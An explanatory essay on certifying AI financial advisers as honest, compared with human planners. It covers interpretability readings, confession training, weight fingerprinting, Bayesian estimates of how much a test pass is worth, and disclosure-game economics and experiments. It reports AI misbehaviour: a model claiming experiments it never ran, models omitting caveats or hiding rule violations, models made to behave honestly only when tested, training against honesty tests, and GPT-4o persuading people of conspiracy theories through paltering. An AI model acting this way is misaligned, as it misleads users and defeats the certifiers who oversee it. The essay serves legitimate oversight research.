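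The tool that Anthropic used is more flexible because it describes internal activity in ordinary language. In one case, Mythos 5.1 had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that, "in my runs", the second version won decisively, although it had not run anything. The tool described the model at that point as inventing the experiment. In other cases, the model appeared to register that a caveat was important but left it out. A reliable reading of this kind would help a certifier judge not only lies but also omissions, which MASK cannot judge.

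However, Anthropic gives no error rates for the tool and applied it mostly to conversations that other monitoring had already flagged. The readings came from an earlier version of the model than the one it released. Internal readings can help to establish belief and match, and they may reveal that a model has classed a conversation as a likely test. They cannot establish identity unless the certifier, or someone the certifier trusts, takes them from the system that savers use.

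Another approach is to train a system to report its own misconduct. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described a method called confessions. After giving an answer, the model writes a separate account of the instructions it had to follow and whether it broke any. During training, a grader rewards this account only for its honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the main answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding a violation. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations it concealed must be higher, because it did not misbehave in every case. If it broke instructions in half of the cases, for example, it would have concealed about 9% of its violations.

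A saver could learn from a confession that the adviser had deliberately avoided mentioning Fund B. But the system can admit only what it recognises as a violation, and if it was instructed to promote Fund A, it may confess nothing because it did as instructed. The certifier must also assume that the model confesses as readily to savers as it did to testers. And the fund company could choose not to show savers the confessions.

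Cryptography can help check whether the model advising a saver is the one that was tested. The certifier can compute a fingerprint of the tested model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. A secure processor in the company's data centre can then sign a statement that it has loaded a file with this fingerprint, and the saver's software can check the signature. This requires trusting the processor's maker. A purely mathematical alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company show that an answer came from the fingerprinted model without revealing the weights, but for large models it still takes far more computing than producing the answer.

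Neither technique shows that the model is honest, and a fingerprint of the weights alone would miss important changes. A shorter post by the benchmark's developers, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, reports that telling models to "always be honest" improved honesty by about 12%. Adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs can have a larger effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an adjustment that raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. A company could switch this adjustment on for the certifier and off for savers without altering the weights file.

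The saver may be talking to more than one model. When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Claude Fable 5.1, for example, another model can take over the conversation. These filters mostly cover subjects such as hacking and biology, so a question about index funds should not trigger them. But a company could build its own switch that uses one model to answer simple questions about fees and another to close the sale. The fingerprint would therefore have to cover the instructions, any adjustments and the software that chooses between models, and the certifier would have to test them together.

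### What a pass is worth

All these errors affect how much a certificate should raise the saver's confidence. Suppose that of 1,000 AI advisers, 800 are honest and 200 are not, and that a test fails 90% of the dishonest ones and 5% of the honest ones. Then 760 honest advisers and 20 dishonest ones pass, so an adviser that passes has a 760 in 780 chance of being honest, or about 97%.

Suppose developers train their systems against the test, and the test then fails only 30% of the dishonest ones. The same 760 honest systems pass, but so do 140 dishonest ones, so the chance that a system that passes is honest falls to 760 in 900, or about 84%. If an adviser from the same population could not take the test, the chance that it is honest would still be 80%.

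In general, if h is the share of advisers that are honest, p the share of honest ones that pass, and q the share of dishonest ones that pass, the chance that an adviser with a certificate is honest is:

hp / (hp + (1 − h)q)

Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds of honesty by p/q. The first test multiplies them by 9.5, from 4 to 1 up to 38 to 1, and the weakened test by less than 1.4. Failing fewer honest systems would hardly help the saver. Even if every honest system passed the first test, the chance that a system that passed is honest would rise only from 97.4% to 97.6%. To make the certificate more informative, a certifier should therefore concentrate on reducing q, the chance that a dishonest system passes.

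The hardest number to measure is q, because the certifier needs systems already known to be dishonest. Researchers can create such systems, and in November 2025 Anthropic's alignment team published a comparison of honesty and lie-detection methods on a varied set of dishonest models. But a model made dishonest for an experiment may be easier to catch than one that a company has trained to pass. The 90% in the example is therefore an assumption, and no published error rate for a real test can yet replace it.

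Training against the test could also make some systems truly honest, which would raise the 80% and partly offset the damage. The danger is greatest if the training only makes lies harder to detect and savers don't hear about it. They would keep trusting certified advisers as if about 1 in 39 were dishonest, when the real figure was about 1 in 6.

### Human ways of proving honesty

The same formula applies to the human planner. One way to check a person's honesty is to watch them speak and decide whether to believe them. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, measured how well this works. They had 100 students each record two 30-second videos, one about a real news event and one about a made-up event. A student could earn $10 for a video if a viewer believed it, and viewers could earn money by guessing correctly. The viewers believed 56% of the true videos and 52%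 of the false ones. At those rates, watching the planner and believing them would raise the saver's confidence from 80% to 81%.

A real client can do better than this in some respects by asking questions, meeting the planner again and looking things up. Lie detectors do not solve the problem. A polygraph records signs of stress, such as pulse and sweating, and an honest person may also be stressed.

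The students overestimated how much their honesty showed. On average, they expected viewers to believe 67% of their true videos, which was too high, and 51% of their false ones, which was nearly right. Many people outside the laboratory also think honesty shows. In a survey of 1,011 Americans, 46% thought a buyer would believe a car seller's true answer, but only 27% thought the buyer would believe the same answer if it were false. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia suggest that truthful people may therefore do too little to show they are credible. An honest planner who thinks clients can already tell has little reason to pay for proof.

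Overestimating how well audiences detect lies may also keep some people honest. In another experiment, 276 students chose whether to record a true or a false video. When a false video paid twice as much, but only if the viewer believed it, 67% still chose to record a true one. When the false video paid twice as much whether or not anyone believed it, only 18% did. Much of the honesty in the first case seems to have come from the students' belief that the truth would be more convincing, so people who learned how poorly audiences detect lies might lie more.

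Other evidence is more favorable about people's honesty. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 experiments in economics, psychology and sociology. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and receives more money for reporting a higher number. A person who cared only about money would always report the highest number, but participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues tested several explanations in new experiments and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

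The pooled data are a better guide than one experiment to how people generally behave. But the 18% shows how far honesty can fall when the setting changes, and neither a die roll nor an invented news story is much like selling a fund on commission. The evidence therefore doesn't establish what share of planners are honest, though that share affects how much a certificate is worth. If 95% of advisers were already honest, the original test would raise the saver's confidence to 99.4%, a gain of about 4 percentage points instead of 17, so even a very good certificate would add little against honest human competitors.

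Reputation is a stronger check than watching someone speak, but it takes time to develop. Suppose a dishonest planner has a 10% chance each year of getting a complaint that clients can find. After ten years, about 35% of dishonest planners would still have a clean record. If 5% of honest planners had received an undeserved complaint by then, a planner with a clean record would have about a 92% chance of being honest.

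| Check | Honest advisers who pass (of 800) | Dishonest advisers who pass (of 200) | Chance that one who passes is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Viewer's judgement of a short video | 448 | 104 | 81% |
| AI test after developers train against it | 760 | 140 | 84% |
| Ten years without a complaint | 760 | 70 | 92% |
| AI test as designed | 760 | 20 | 97% |

Every row except the video uses invented error rates, so the order could easily change. For example, a clean record would mean much less if clients rarely discovered bad advice. This is a serious problem with retirement savings, where a client may take decades to notice an excessive fee and may then blame the market. Clients also can't use this check on a new planner, who has no record yet.

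A planner can offer faster evidence by agreeing in advance to a penalty for lying. The planner can sign a sworn statement that the recommendation reflects their real opinion. A lie then risks prosecution, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the planner believed, which is the same difficulty the AI certifier faces. The planner can also post a bond, a sum of money that they forfeit if an arbitrator finds a lie. Like a fine, the bond must be large enough to make up for the lies that nobody proves. The saver can see the bond before buying anything. It gives the planner a reason to state their beliefs truthfully, though it doesn't reveal what those beliefs are. A small firm may not have the money to set aside, and a company that runs an AI adviser could post a bond just as easily as a planner.

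### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

Human advisers can offer evidence of their honesty, so the claim that they cannot verify it is too strong if it means they have none. They even have an advantage on identity, because a client can see that the planner across the table is the person who built the reputation, whereas a company can replace an AI model overnight. Humans can also take a test like MASK. A regulator could ask a planner in a neutral setting which of two funds is better for a certain kind of client, and later send an undercover client of that kind. If the planner recommended the other fund, the regulator would have good evidence of dishonesty.

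The regulator could not repeat this often. The planner would remember the neutral question and eventually grow suspicious of the visitors, and could behave differently next month. A certifier can ask an AI system thousands of questions, starting afresh each time, and vary one word to see what changes. Readings of the system's internal states add evidence that no planner can currently supply. So the claim is more accurate if it means that humans cannot take a large, repeatable test of their honesty before they start work.

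Verification can also cost less per client for an AI adviser, because one test can cover every copy. A $1 million certification would cost $1 per client for a system with a million clients. Five undercover visits at $400 each would cost $20 per client for a planner with 100 clients, and would still provide far less evidence. This advantage depends on clients using the same system that was tested. If the company can change the model, its instructions or its internal adjustments without a new test, clients may be relying on evidence about a system they are not using, and a human planner with a clean ten-year record may be the better-verified adviser.

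## Working out who gains in theory

Suppose a certifier overcomes these problems, so that savers can rely on the AI adviser never to say anything false. The AI's advice is then verifiable disclosure, meaning that it may stay silent but cannot lie, while the human planner still has only cheap talk. Economists have modelled both settings since the early 1980s, and their models allow a numerical comparison of the two advisers.

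Let Fund A's quality be a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The saver hears the adviser and then estimates the quality as accurately as possible. A convenient measure of the advice is the saver's mean squared error, which is the squared gap between the estimate and the true quality, averaged over all the qualities the fund might have. With no advice, the saver's best estimate is 0.5 and the error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

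### How silence gives an informed adviser away

Grossman and Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. The argument is easiest to follow with a few quality levels instead of a continuous scale. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) uses levels 1 to 5, all equally likely. The adviser knows the fund's level and wants the saver to estimate it as high as possible. The adviser can prove the level at no cost or say nothing.

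1. Suppose that advisers never disclose. Silence then carries no information, and the saver estimates the average, 3. An adviser whose fund is a 4 or a 5 does better by proving it.
2. Once those advisers speak, a silent adviser's fund must be a 1, 2 or 3, so the saver's estimate after silence falls to 2. An adviser with a 3 now prefers to prove it.
3. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, and the estimate falls to 1.5. An adviser with a 2 speaks as well.
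4. Only an adviser with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, so the saver takes silence to mean 1.

The chain cannot stop earlier, because the saver's estimate after silence is an average over the funds the adviser stays silent about, and the best of those funds is above the average unless they are all the same. This process is called unravelling, and it also works on the continuous scale. An AI adviser that always knows the fund's quality reveals it, and the saver's error is 0, however much the company wants to sell.

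The result holds only if the saver knows that the adviser is informed and becomes suspicious when it stays silent. Jin and colleagues found that listeners in their experiments were not suspicious enough of silence. In the extreme case, if the saver always took silence to mean an average fund, the adviser could hide every fund below 0.5. The error would then be 0.042 instead of 0, even though the adviser never lied.

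### When the adviser may not know

An AI adviser may also be silent because it has no reliable evidence about the fund. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this possibility to explain why company managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price. Suppose the adviser is informed with probability p, and an uninformed adviser cannot prove that it has no evidence. An adviser with bad news can then stay silent, and the client cannot tell it apart from an uninformed one.

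Let T be the lowest quality that an informed adviser discloses. The saver meets silence in two cases. The adviser is uninformed with probability 1 − p, and the fund's average quality is then 1/2. Or the adviser is informed but the fund is below T, which has probability pT, and the average quality is then T/2. The saver's estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two:

((1 − p)/2 + pT²/2) / ((1 − p) + pT)

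An adviser whose fund is exactly at T must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal T. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that exactly one threshold satisfies the condition and that it is always below the average quality. When every quality is equally likely, the solution is:

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If the AI is informed three times in four, T is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 1/3. It discloses any quality above 1/3 and conceals the rest, and the saver estimates 1/3 whenever it is silent. The saver's error is T²/3, which is 1/27, or 0.037. About 0.021 of that would remain even if the AI hid nothing, because it is uninformed in a quarter of cases. The other 0.016 arises because the AI conceals low qualities, which also makes the saver suspicious of AI advisers that really are uninformed.

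A certificate of honesty could remove this second part. Dye's uninformed managers cannot credibly say that they are uninformed, but an AI certified never to state anything it disbelieves can. It can say "I have no reliable evidence about this fund", which an informed AI could not. The uninformed AI gains by saying so, since the saver's estimate rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Silence then comes only from informed advisers, the chain of disclosures starts again, and the error falls to 0.021. This is a theoretical argument for a standard based on belief, since a rule that covers only facts in public records would not make the statement of ignorance believable. Such a standard requires a certifier who can check what information the AI has, which is harder than checking a fee.

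The company could respond by withholding information from its AI. Jin and colleagues mention earlier work by Matthews and Postlewaite on sellers who avoid collecting data about quality so that nobody can demand it. Similarly, a fund company might give its AI adviser no access to Fund A's long-term returns, so that the adviser could truthfully say it doesn't know them.

Disclosure may also be costly, either because the proof itself costs money or because competitors can use the information. Verrecchia added such a cost, c, in 1983. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the adviser discloses only when the fund's quality is above 2c. With a cost of 0.1, advisers with funds below 0.2 stay silent, but the saver knows roughly what their silence means, so the error is only 0.0007. The cost would have to reach about 0.38 to cause as much error as an AI that is uninformed a quarter of the time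 and cannot prove when it is.

### What an unverified human can convey

The standard model of the human planner comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). The planner always knows the fund's quality and wants the saver to overestimate it by a fixed amount, called the bias. If the bias is 0.1 and the fund's quality is 0.5, the planner wants the saver to estimate 0.6. The saver knows the bias but cannot check anything the planner says.

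If savers believed exact numbers, the planner would add 0.1 to each, so savers can believe only rough statements. With a bias of 0.1, the planner can convey only whether the fund's quality is below or above 0.3. A saver who hears "below" estimates 0.15, and one who hears "above" estimates 0.65. A planner whose fund's quality is exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Planners with worse funds prefer the lower estimate, and planners with better funds prefer the higher one, so neither group has a reason to misreport.

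A boundary at 0.5 would fail because the two estimates would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a planner with a 0.45 fund, who wants 0.55, would say "above". A third statement is also impossible because each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4, and three such ranges would not fit between 0 and 1.

The error within a range of length L is L²/12, and the fund falls in that range with probability L. The saver's average error is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. As the bias grows, the boundary moves down and the upper range becomes less informative. At a bias of 0.25, the boundary reaches 0 and the planner can convey nothing.

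The planner loses from this as well. Hasani Balyani and colleagues show that the planner's loss equals the saver's error plus the square of the bias, for a total of 0.041 here. If the planner could prove the quality every time, the loss would be 0.010. Even a moderately biased planner would therefore be better off under an enforceable honesty rule.

### Comparing the two

The same formulas give the saver's error for other levels of knowledge and bias. In the table, every human adviser is always informed, and every AI adviser aims for the highest estimate it can get.

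| Adviser | Saver's mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 |
| Human with a bias of 0.2 | 0.061 |
| AI informed half the time | 0.057 |
| AI informed three times in four | 0.037 |
| Human with a bias of 0.1 | 0.031 |
| AI informed nine times in ten | 0.019 |
| Human with a bias of 0.05 | 0.016 |
| AI that is always informed | 0 |

The human with a bias of 0.1 is slightly more useful to the saver than the AI that is informed three-quarters of the time. For biases between 1/12 and 1/4, the saver's error with a human adviser is 1/48 plus the square of the bias. This equals the AI's error of 1/27 at a bias of about 0.127, and the saver does better with the AI if the human's bias is larger. The AI would have to be informed about 81% of the time to match the human with a bias of 0.1.

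This comparison favours the human planner in two ways, the first being that the planner knows more than the AI. If the planner, like the AI, is informed only three times in four, and the saver can tell when, the saver's error rises to 0.044 and the planner beats the AI only for biases below about 0.068.

Second, the AI has the more extreme motive. Suppose it wants the estimate to be only 0.1 too high, as the planner does. It then no longer wants to pass off a terrible fund as a mediocre one, and conceals only qualities between 0.24 and 0.44. The error falls to 0.024, below the fully informed human's 0.031. The human therefore wins narrowly in this example only because it has both better knowledge and a milder motive. If either were equal, the AI that cannot lie would be the better adviser.

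Two other considerations favor the human planner. The saver could skip the conversation and let the planner choose, as clients do when they hand over their money to a manager. The planner would act on the full information but aim 0.1 too high, for an error of 0.01. Delegating in this way gives a smaller error than the partly informed AI as long as the planner's bias is below about 0.19. In laboratory studies cited by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, people with conflicting interests also often conveyed more than the theory allows, so the table's figures for the human are probably too pessimistic.

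The model also reduces a fund to one number. *Strategic Argumentation* considers a financial adviser who cannot lie but has several facts to choose from and may have an agenda. Such an adviser can select the favourable facts, and the saver may not know how many others exist.

### If lying costs the human something

In practice, a human adviser has some reasons not to exaggerate, which may include the risk of an audit, the effort of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for this that rises with the square of the exaggeration.

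If the planner has a bias of 0.1 and the cost parameter is 0.25, exaggerating by 0.2 bothers the planner as much as an estimate that misses the planner's ideal by 0.1. In the simplest outcome of the model, a planner with a 0.5 fund claims about 0.85, and the saver, who expects the exaggeration, correctly works back to 0.5. The saver can do this for funds up to about 0.62. Above that, planners all make the highest possible claim, so the saver cannot tell them apart. The saver's error is 0.0045, about an eighth of the partly informed AI's. Even at a bias of 0.25, where cheap talk conveys nothing, the same lying cost reduces the error to about 0.032.

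A moderate lying cost can therefore reverse the comparison. But the planner incurs this cost for exaggerations that fool nobody, and an honest planner does even worse, because a saver who expects inflated claims would take an honest "0.5" to mean about 0.21. That planner would benefit from verification. The result also depends on savers knowing how much to discount claims. A saver who believed the claim of 0.85 would overrate the fund by 0.35.

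### Rival advisers

The saver could consult a second adviser who wants the opposite of what the first wants. Milgrom and Roberts proved in 1986, in a result summarised by Gentzkow and Kamenica, that when advisers cannot lie, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one adviser wants it known. The saver no longer has to work out what one adviser's silence means, because the other supplies the bad news.

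Advisers with opposed interests also help when they may be uninformed. Suppose the saver consults two AI systems, each informed three times in four. One has an incentive to raise the saver's estimate of Fund A, and the other, which sells Fund B, has an incentive to lower it. If both are silent, the saver estimates 0.5. The first system, when informed, therefore discloses any quality above 0.5, and the second, when informed, discloses any quality below 0.5. The error falls from 0.037 to 0.021, the same as if a single AI could prove when it was uninformed.

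Competition between advisers doesn't bring out the truth if they share an interest in hiding it. Two companies that both sell expensive funds may compete over whose fund is better, but neither wants the saver to hear that a cheap index fund would beat both. A regulator who relies on competition has to make sure that somebody in the market profits from revealing each important truth.

Competing human advisers can also inform the saver if false evidence is hard enough to produce. Vaccari (2023) studies two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests, and notes that a decision maker can rely on them when misreporting would lose them more than they could gain. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that the best way to consult people who can fabricate data, but waste resources by doing so, is to hear advisers with opposed interests one after the other, in public. Of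 the arrangements it considers, only this one is efficient, resists collusion and involves no more consultation than necessary.

Competition between a certified AI and an uncertified human can also help the saver. The planner who sells Fund B knows what to ask about Fund A, and can ask the AI in front of the saver. The AI has to answer truthfully or visibly refuse, so the saver gets the planner's expertise without having to trust the planner. Some of the benefit of the AI's verified honesty would then go to its human competitor.

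### Commitments that hold only sometimes

A certificate may be reliable in some conversations and not in others, for instance because the company sometimes switches to a different model. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that whether savers want the certificate to hold as often as possible depends on who designs the report.

In their example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is good or bad with equal probability, and the firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none (0). In a good economy, a large investment earns 1 and a small one earns 3/4. In a bad economy, a large investment loses 1 and a small one loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes the large investment only if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, and invests nothing if it thinks the chance is below 1/4. The leader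 announces how the central bank will prepare a report, and the bank follows that method with some probability. Otherwise, the leader secretly chooses what the report says.

If the bank always follows the method, the leader deliberately picks an imprecise one that gives the right answer only three times in four. That is just accurate enough for a favourable report to bring a large investment, while an unfavourable report still brings a small one. The leader gets 1.5 on average. The firm earns 1/4, the same as it would with no report.

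If the bank follows the method only two times in three, the firm would no longer invest heavily based on such a vague report, so the leader has to commission a fully accurate one to offset the risk of interference. The firm's average profit rises to 1/3, and the leader's average investment falls to 4/3. If the bank follows the method even slightly less often, the firm won't make a large investment even when the method is fully accurate, and the leader's average investment drops abruptly to 1.

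| Bank follows the announced method | Who chooses the method | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Leader | 1 | 1/4 |
| Two times in three | Leader | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Always | Leader | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| Always | A rule that requires full accuracy | 1 | 1/2 |

The last row is not in the original example but follows from the same payoffs, and it shows why a rule-maker should be careful about what a certificate guarantees. A company could publish a method that rates funds generously, then have its AI apply it faithfully and report the results honestly. If the certifier confirms only that the AI follows the published method, the company becomes more persuasive and clients may gain nothing. Clients do best when the rule also sets the quality of the information. Without such a rule, occasional unreliability can help clients by forcing the company to offer better information,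 but only until trust collapses.

### Whether certification should be compulsory

Honest AI companies have a reason to seek certification voluntarily, because savers will become suspicious of systems that lack it. If all 1,000 AI advisers in the earlier example choose to take the test as designed, 780 pass, as before, and 97% of those are honest. Of the 220 without a certificate, only 40, or 18%, are honest.

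Making the same test compulsory would take the 220 systems that do not pass off the market. This matters most to savers who would not have noticed that a certificate was missing. A company that would rather leave savers guessing could also no longer choose not to apply. A certificate would be no more informative than before, since 97% of the systems that pass would still be honest.

Removing uncertified AI systems could help human planners too. Savers know that planners cannot get a certificate, so if they think 80% of planners are honest, the lack of one should not change that estimate. Planners are like Dye's uninformed manager, whose silence has an innocent explanation. But an uncertified AI can exploit that explanation by posing as a person online. If the 220 rejected systems mixed undetectably with 1,000 planners, only 69% of the combined group would be honest, and savers would trust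 every planner less. A ban on uncertified systems prevents this, as would a reliable label showing which advisers are AI.

Making certification mandatory loses information when the test is weak. In the earlier example, 84% of certified systems were honest after developers trained against the test, assuming everyone applied. Suppose that under a voluntary scheme half of the dishonest companies stay away because they fear a published failure. Then 70 dishonest systems pass instead of 140, alongside the same 760 honest ones, and the honest share rises to 92%. Under the voluntary scheme, the decision to apply is itself evidence of honesty, and a mandate removes that evidence. The loss is small if the test is good, or if dishonest companies want the certificate enough to apply anyway.

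Companies may also spend too much on certification. Smith points out that in these models disclosure does not change the market's average valuation. It raises estimates of good firms and lowers estimates of bad ones by the same total amount, so firms as a group would save money by committing never to disclose. AI companies likewise pay for certification mainly to avoid being mistaken for worse competitors. Savers may still gain more than the companies spend. Milgrom therefore leaves open whether sellers who pay for their own testing do too little or too much of it. A mandate sets the amount of testing by law, and a $1 million certification would cost $1,000 per client for a system with a thousand clients. Honest small developers would have to leave the market, whereas a voluntary scheme would let them stay and try to earn trust in other ways.

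A mandate to reveal the adviser's objective raises a separate problem, because an adviser whose motives are known may disclose less. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who profits more from some products than from others and discloses information to steer buyers toward the profitable ones. If buyers can see which products those are, steering becomes less effective, and the seller may stop disclosing information that buyers found useful. Buyers can therefore be worse off when they understand the seller's motives. A rule requiring the fund company to show its instruction to favour Fund A may need to be combined with a duty to disclose basic facts about the funds.

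All of this assumes that savers respond to certificates, or at least notice when one is missing. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* gives a reason to doubt this, especially where companies sell similar products. It warns that flattery may win more users than checkable information. In most markets a buyer can separate the advertisement from the product, but an AI's answer is both. Users have to check the answer themselves, which is hardest for those who know least about the subject. The paper argues from incentives and offers no data on what companies earn.

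Whether a certified adviser gains depends on how many savers look for a certificate. Suppose it competes with a more charming uncertified adviser, and wins 90% of the savers who look and 30% of those who don't. It gets more than half the market only if more than a third of savers look. If fewer do, the company would do better to spend its money on making its adviser more charming.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* adds that each user can sensibly skip the check even though everyone is worse off when nobody checks, and that institutions can change this with audits and penalties. Compulsory certification is therefore most useful where savers pay little attention to certificates, because it protects them even if they don't look. In those markets, a certificate would do little to draw clients away from human planners.

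## Testing what an adviser can do without lying

An adviser that cannot lie can still stay silent, select the truths that suit it, or offer so many truths that a rival cannot keep up. In theory, listeners soon infer that a silent adviser is hiding something unfavourable (unravelling), and economists have tested this prediction in the laboratory. The experiments on selective truth and on quantity are more recent and use AI chatbots.

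### Staying silent

Jin and colleagues had 324 people play the five-level disclosure game for money over 45 rounds, and everyone knew the rules and payoffs. The adviser saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A listener then guessed the number. Listeners earned more when their guesses were accurate, and advisers earned more when the guesses were high.

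If the theory were right, advisers would report every number above 1, and listeners would guess 1 whenever they heard nothing. The table gives the results for two groups. In the first, players kept the same role throughout and never learned the numbers that advisers had hidden. In the second, players changed roles at random and saw the true number after every round.

| | No feedback | Feedback after every round |
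|---|---|---|
| Advisers who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Advisers who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 50.2% |
| Advisers who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Advisers who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| Advisers who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| Listeners' average guess after silence | 2.24 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.68 |

Without feedback, listeners overestimated the hidden numbers by about half a point, so an adviser with a 2 gained by saying nothing, and most did. Listeners thought advisers had reported only 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was 42%, so they seem to have imagined more 2s among the hidden numbers than there were. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, listeners' losses from bad guesses barely changed.

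The ban on lying still helped listeners a lot, even though they trusted silence too much. Across all sessions, advisers stayed silent in 35% of rounds. If every listener had made the average guess in those rounds, the mean squared error would have been about 0.40, compared with the 0 that the theory predicts and 2 for a listener with no information. Individual guesses varied, so the real error was somewhat larger, but the ban removed roughly four fifths of the uncertainty.

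Feedback eventually removed most of the listeners' remaining overestimate. In the last 15 rounds, listeners who saw the true number each time guessed 1.50 on average after silence, when the hidden numbers averaged 1.46. Those who kept the same role without feedback still guessed 2.18, when the true average was 1.59. A third group changed roles without feedback and did about as badly, so playing the adviser was not enough to make people suspicious of silence.

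Summary statistics did not help either. Near the end, Jin and colleagues showed the third group how often advisers had reported and hidden each number. The group's average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17. This is discouraging for a regulator who hopes to protect savers by publishing figures on what advisers tend to leave out. Jin and colleagues' published conclusion covers listeners who lack repeated feedback, and a saver choosing a retirement fund is an extreme case. Requiring advisers to state the annual fee would be safer than relying on savers to notice its absence.

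### Revealing one fact and hiding another

An adviser can mention some of a fund's features and skip others. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) repeated the game without feedback with 120 students, half of whom played a version with two numbers. The adviser could show both, one or neither. Farina and Leccese expected listeners to become more sceptical and advisers to reveal more, because a blank space next to a reported number should look suspicious.

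Only the advisers behaved as expected. They reported 33% of the 1s and 2s, twice the rate in the one-number game, because they thought listeners would be suspicious of a lone blank. But listeners' average guess for a hidden number was 2.58, higher than the 2.25 in the one-number game, although the hidden numbers were almost as low. Listeners overestimated hidden numbers by about 0.7 on average, up from about 0.5.

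In 37% of rounds, advisers revealed exactly one number, and the number they withheld was nearly always the lower one or equal to the other. They could have profited by doing this more often, but a mistaken belief about the audience made them more honest. A company that tests its adviser on thousands of savers would probably discover the mistake. It could then have the adviser volunteer Fund A's good record, leave out the annual fee, and expect savers to think no worse of the fee because it was left out.

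### A ban on lying compared with a binding promise

An AI company could bind its adviser to a published method of reporting instead of accepting a ban on lies. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) compared the two approaches in one experiment.

An urn held one red ball and two blue ones. The listener won $2 for guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and the adviser won $2 whenever the listener guessed red. The adviser announced a reporting plan, then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan. Depending on the session, the original plan determined the message 20%, 80% or 100% of the time. Advisers could say anything in half the sessions, while in the rest they could not name the wrong colour but could send a message that named neither colour.

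In theory, the ban makes no difference when the plan always binds. An adviser who is free to lie announces that it will say "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. Someone who hears "red" is then equally likely to be right with either guess, so may as well guess red. Under the ban, the adviser gets the same result by sending the neutral message in those cases. When the plan binds less firmly, the ban should matter a great deal, because an adviser free to lie would say "red" every time it could change the plan.

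Fréchette and colleagues measured information as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a rational listener would make. When the plan held 80% of the time, the correlation for advisers who could lie was 0.43 for their plans and 0.02 for the messages they substituted after seeing the ball. For advisers who could not lie, it was 0.83 for the plans and 0.99 for the substitutes. Both differences are in the direction the theory predicts.

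When the plan always held, the ban should have made no difference, but listeners still got more information with it than without it. Some advisers seem to have ignored that their promise was binding. Those who could lie announced plans that nobody had reason to believe, and those who could not lie revealed more than they needed to. A ban on false statements is therefore worth having even for an adviser that follows a published method. But a company with time and money to design its method might not repeat the students' mistake, and then the ban would add less than it did in the laboratory.

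### Misleading people with accurate claims

An adviser in these games can only reveal or withhold a fact, but in a conversation it can also arrange true facts to suggest something false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,724 Americans, that tested how far this can mislead people. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated the chance that it was true from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory.

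The first experiment used a version of the model without safeguards, and the second used the ordinary model. The third used the ordinary model with an added instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". An automated fact-checker scored every claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | Average accuracy, for / against |
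|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 / 79 |
| Ordinary model | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 / 89 |
| Ordinary model with the truth instruction | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 / 91 |

Without the instruction, the model promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it refuted them. The instruction made it 60% less effective at promoting them and had no clear effect on how well it refuted them. A truth rule would therefore reduce an AI adviser's persuasiveness only a little when the facts support its position, and much more when they don't.

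Part of the fall came from the model changing sides. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really do so. It often started out supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. The averages imply that the model still raised belief by about 8 points in the remaining conversations. Costello and colleagues describe this effect as 67% smaller than the ordinary model's, but their other figures fit a reduction of about a third, which would leave 67% of the effect. A truthful adviser that sticks to its assignment may therefore keep more of its power to mislead than the headline result suggests.

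Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. For example, the CIA did withhold information from the official inquiry into President Kennedy's death, but it does not follow that the agency killed him.

Paltering is a plausible explanation, though nobody measured how much of the effect it caused. Under the truth instruction, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 8.2 points, which supports the explanation. But an average accuracy of 90 allows for some false claims, which may have contributed.

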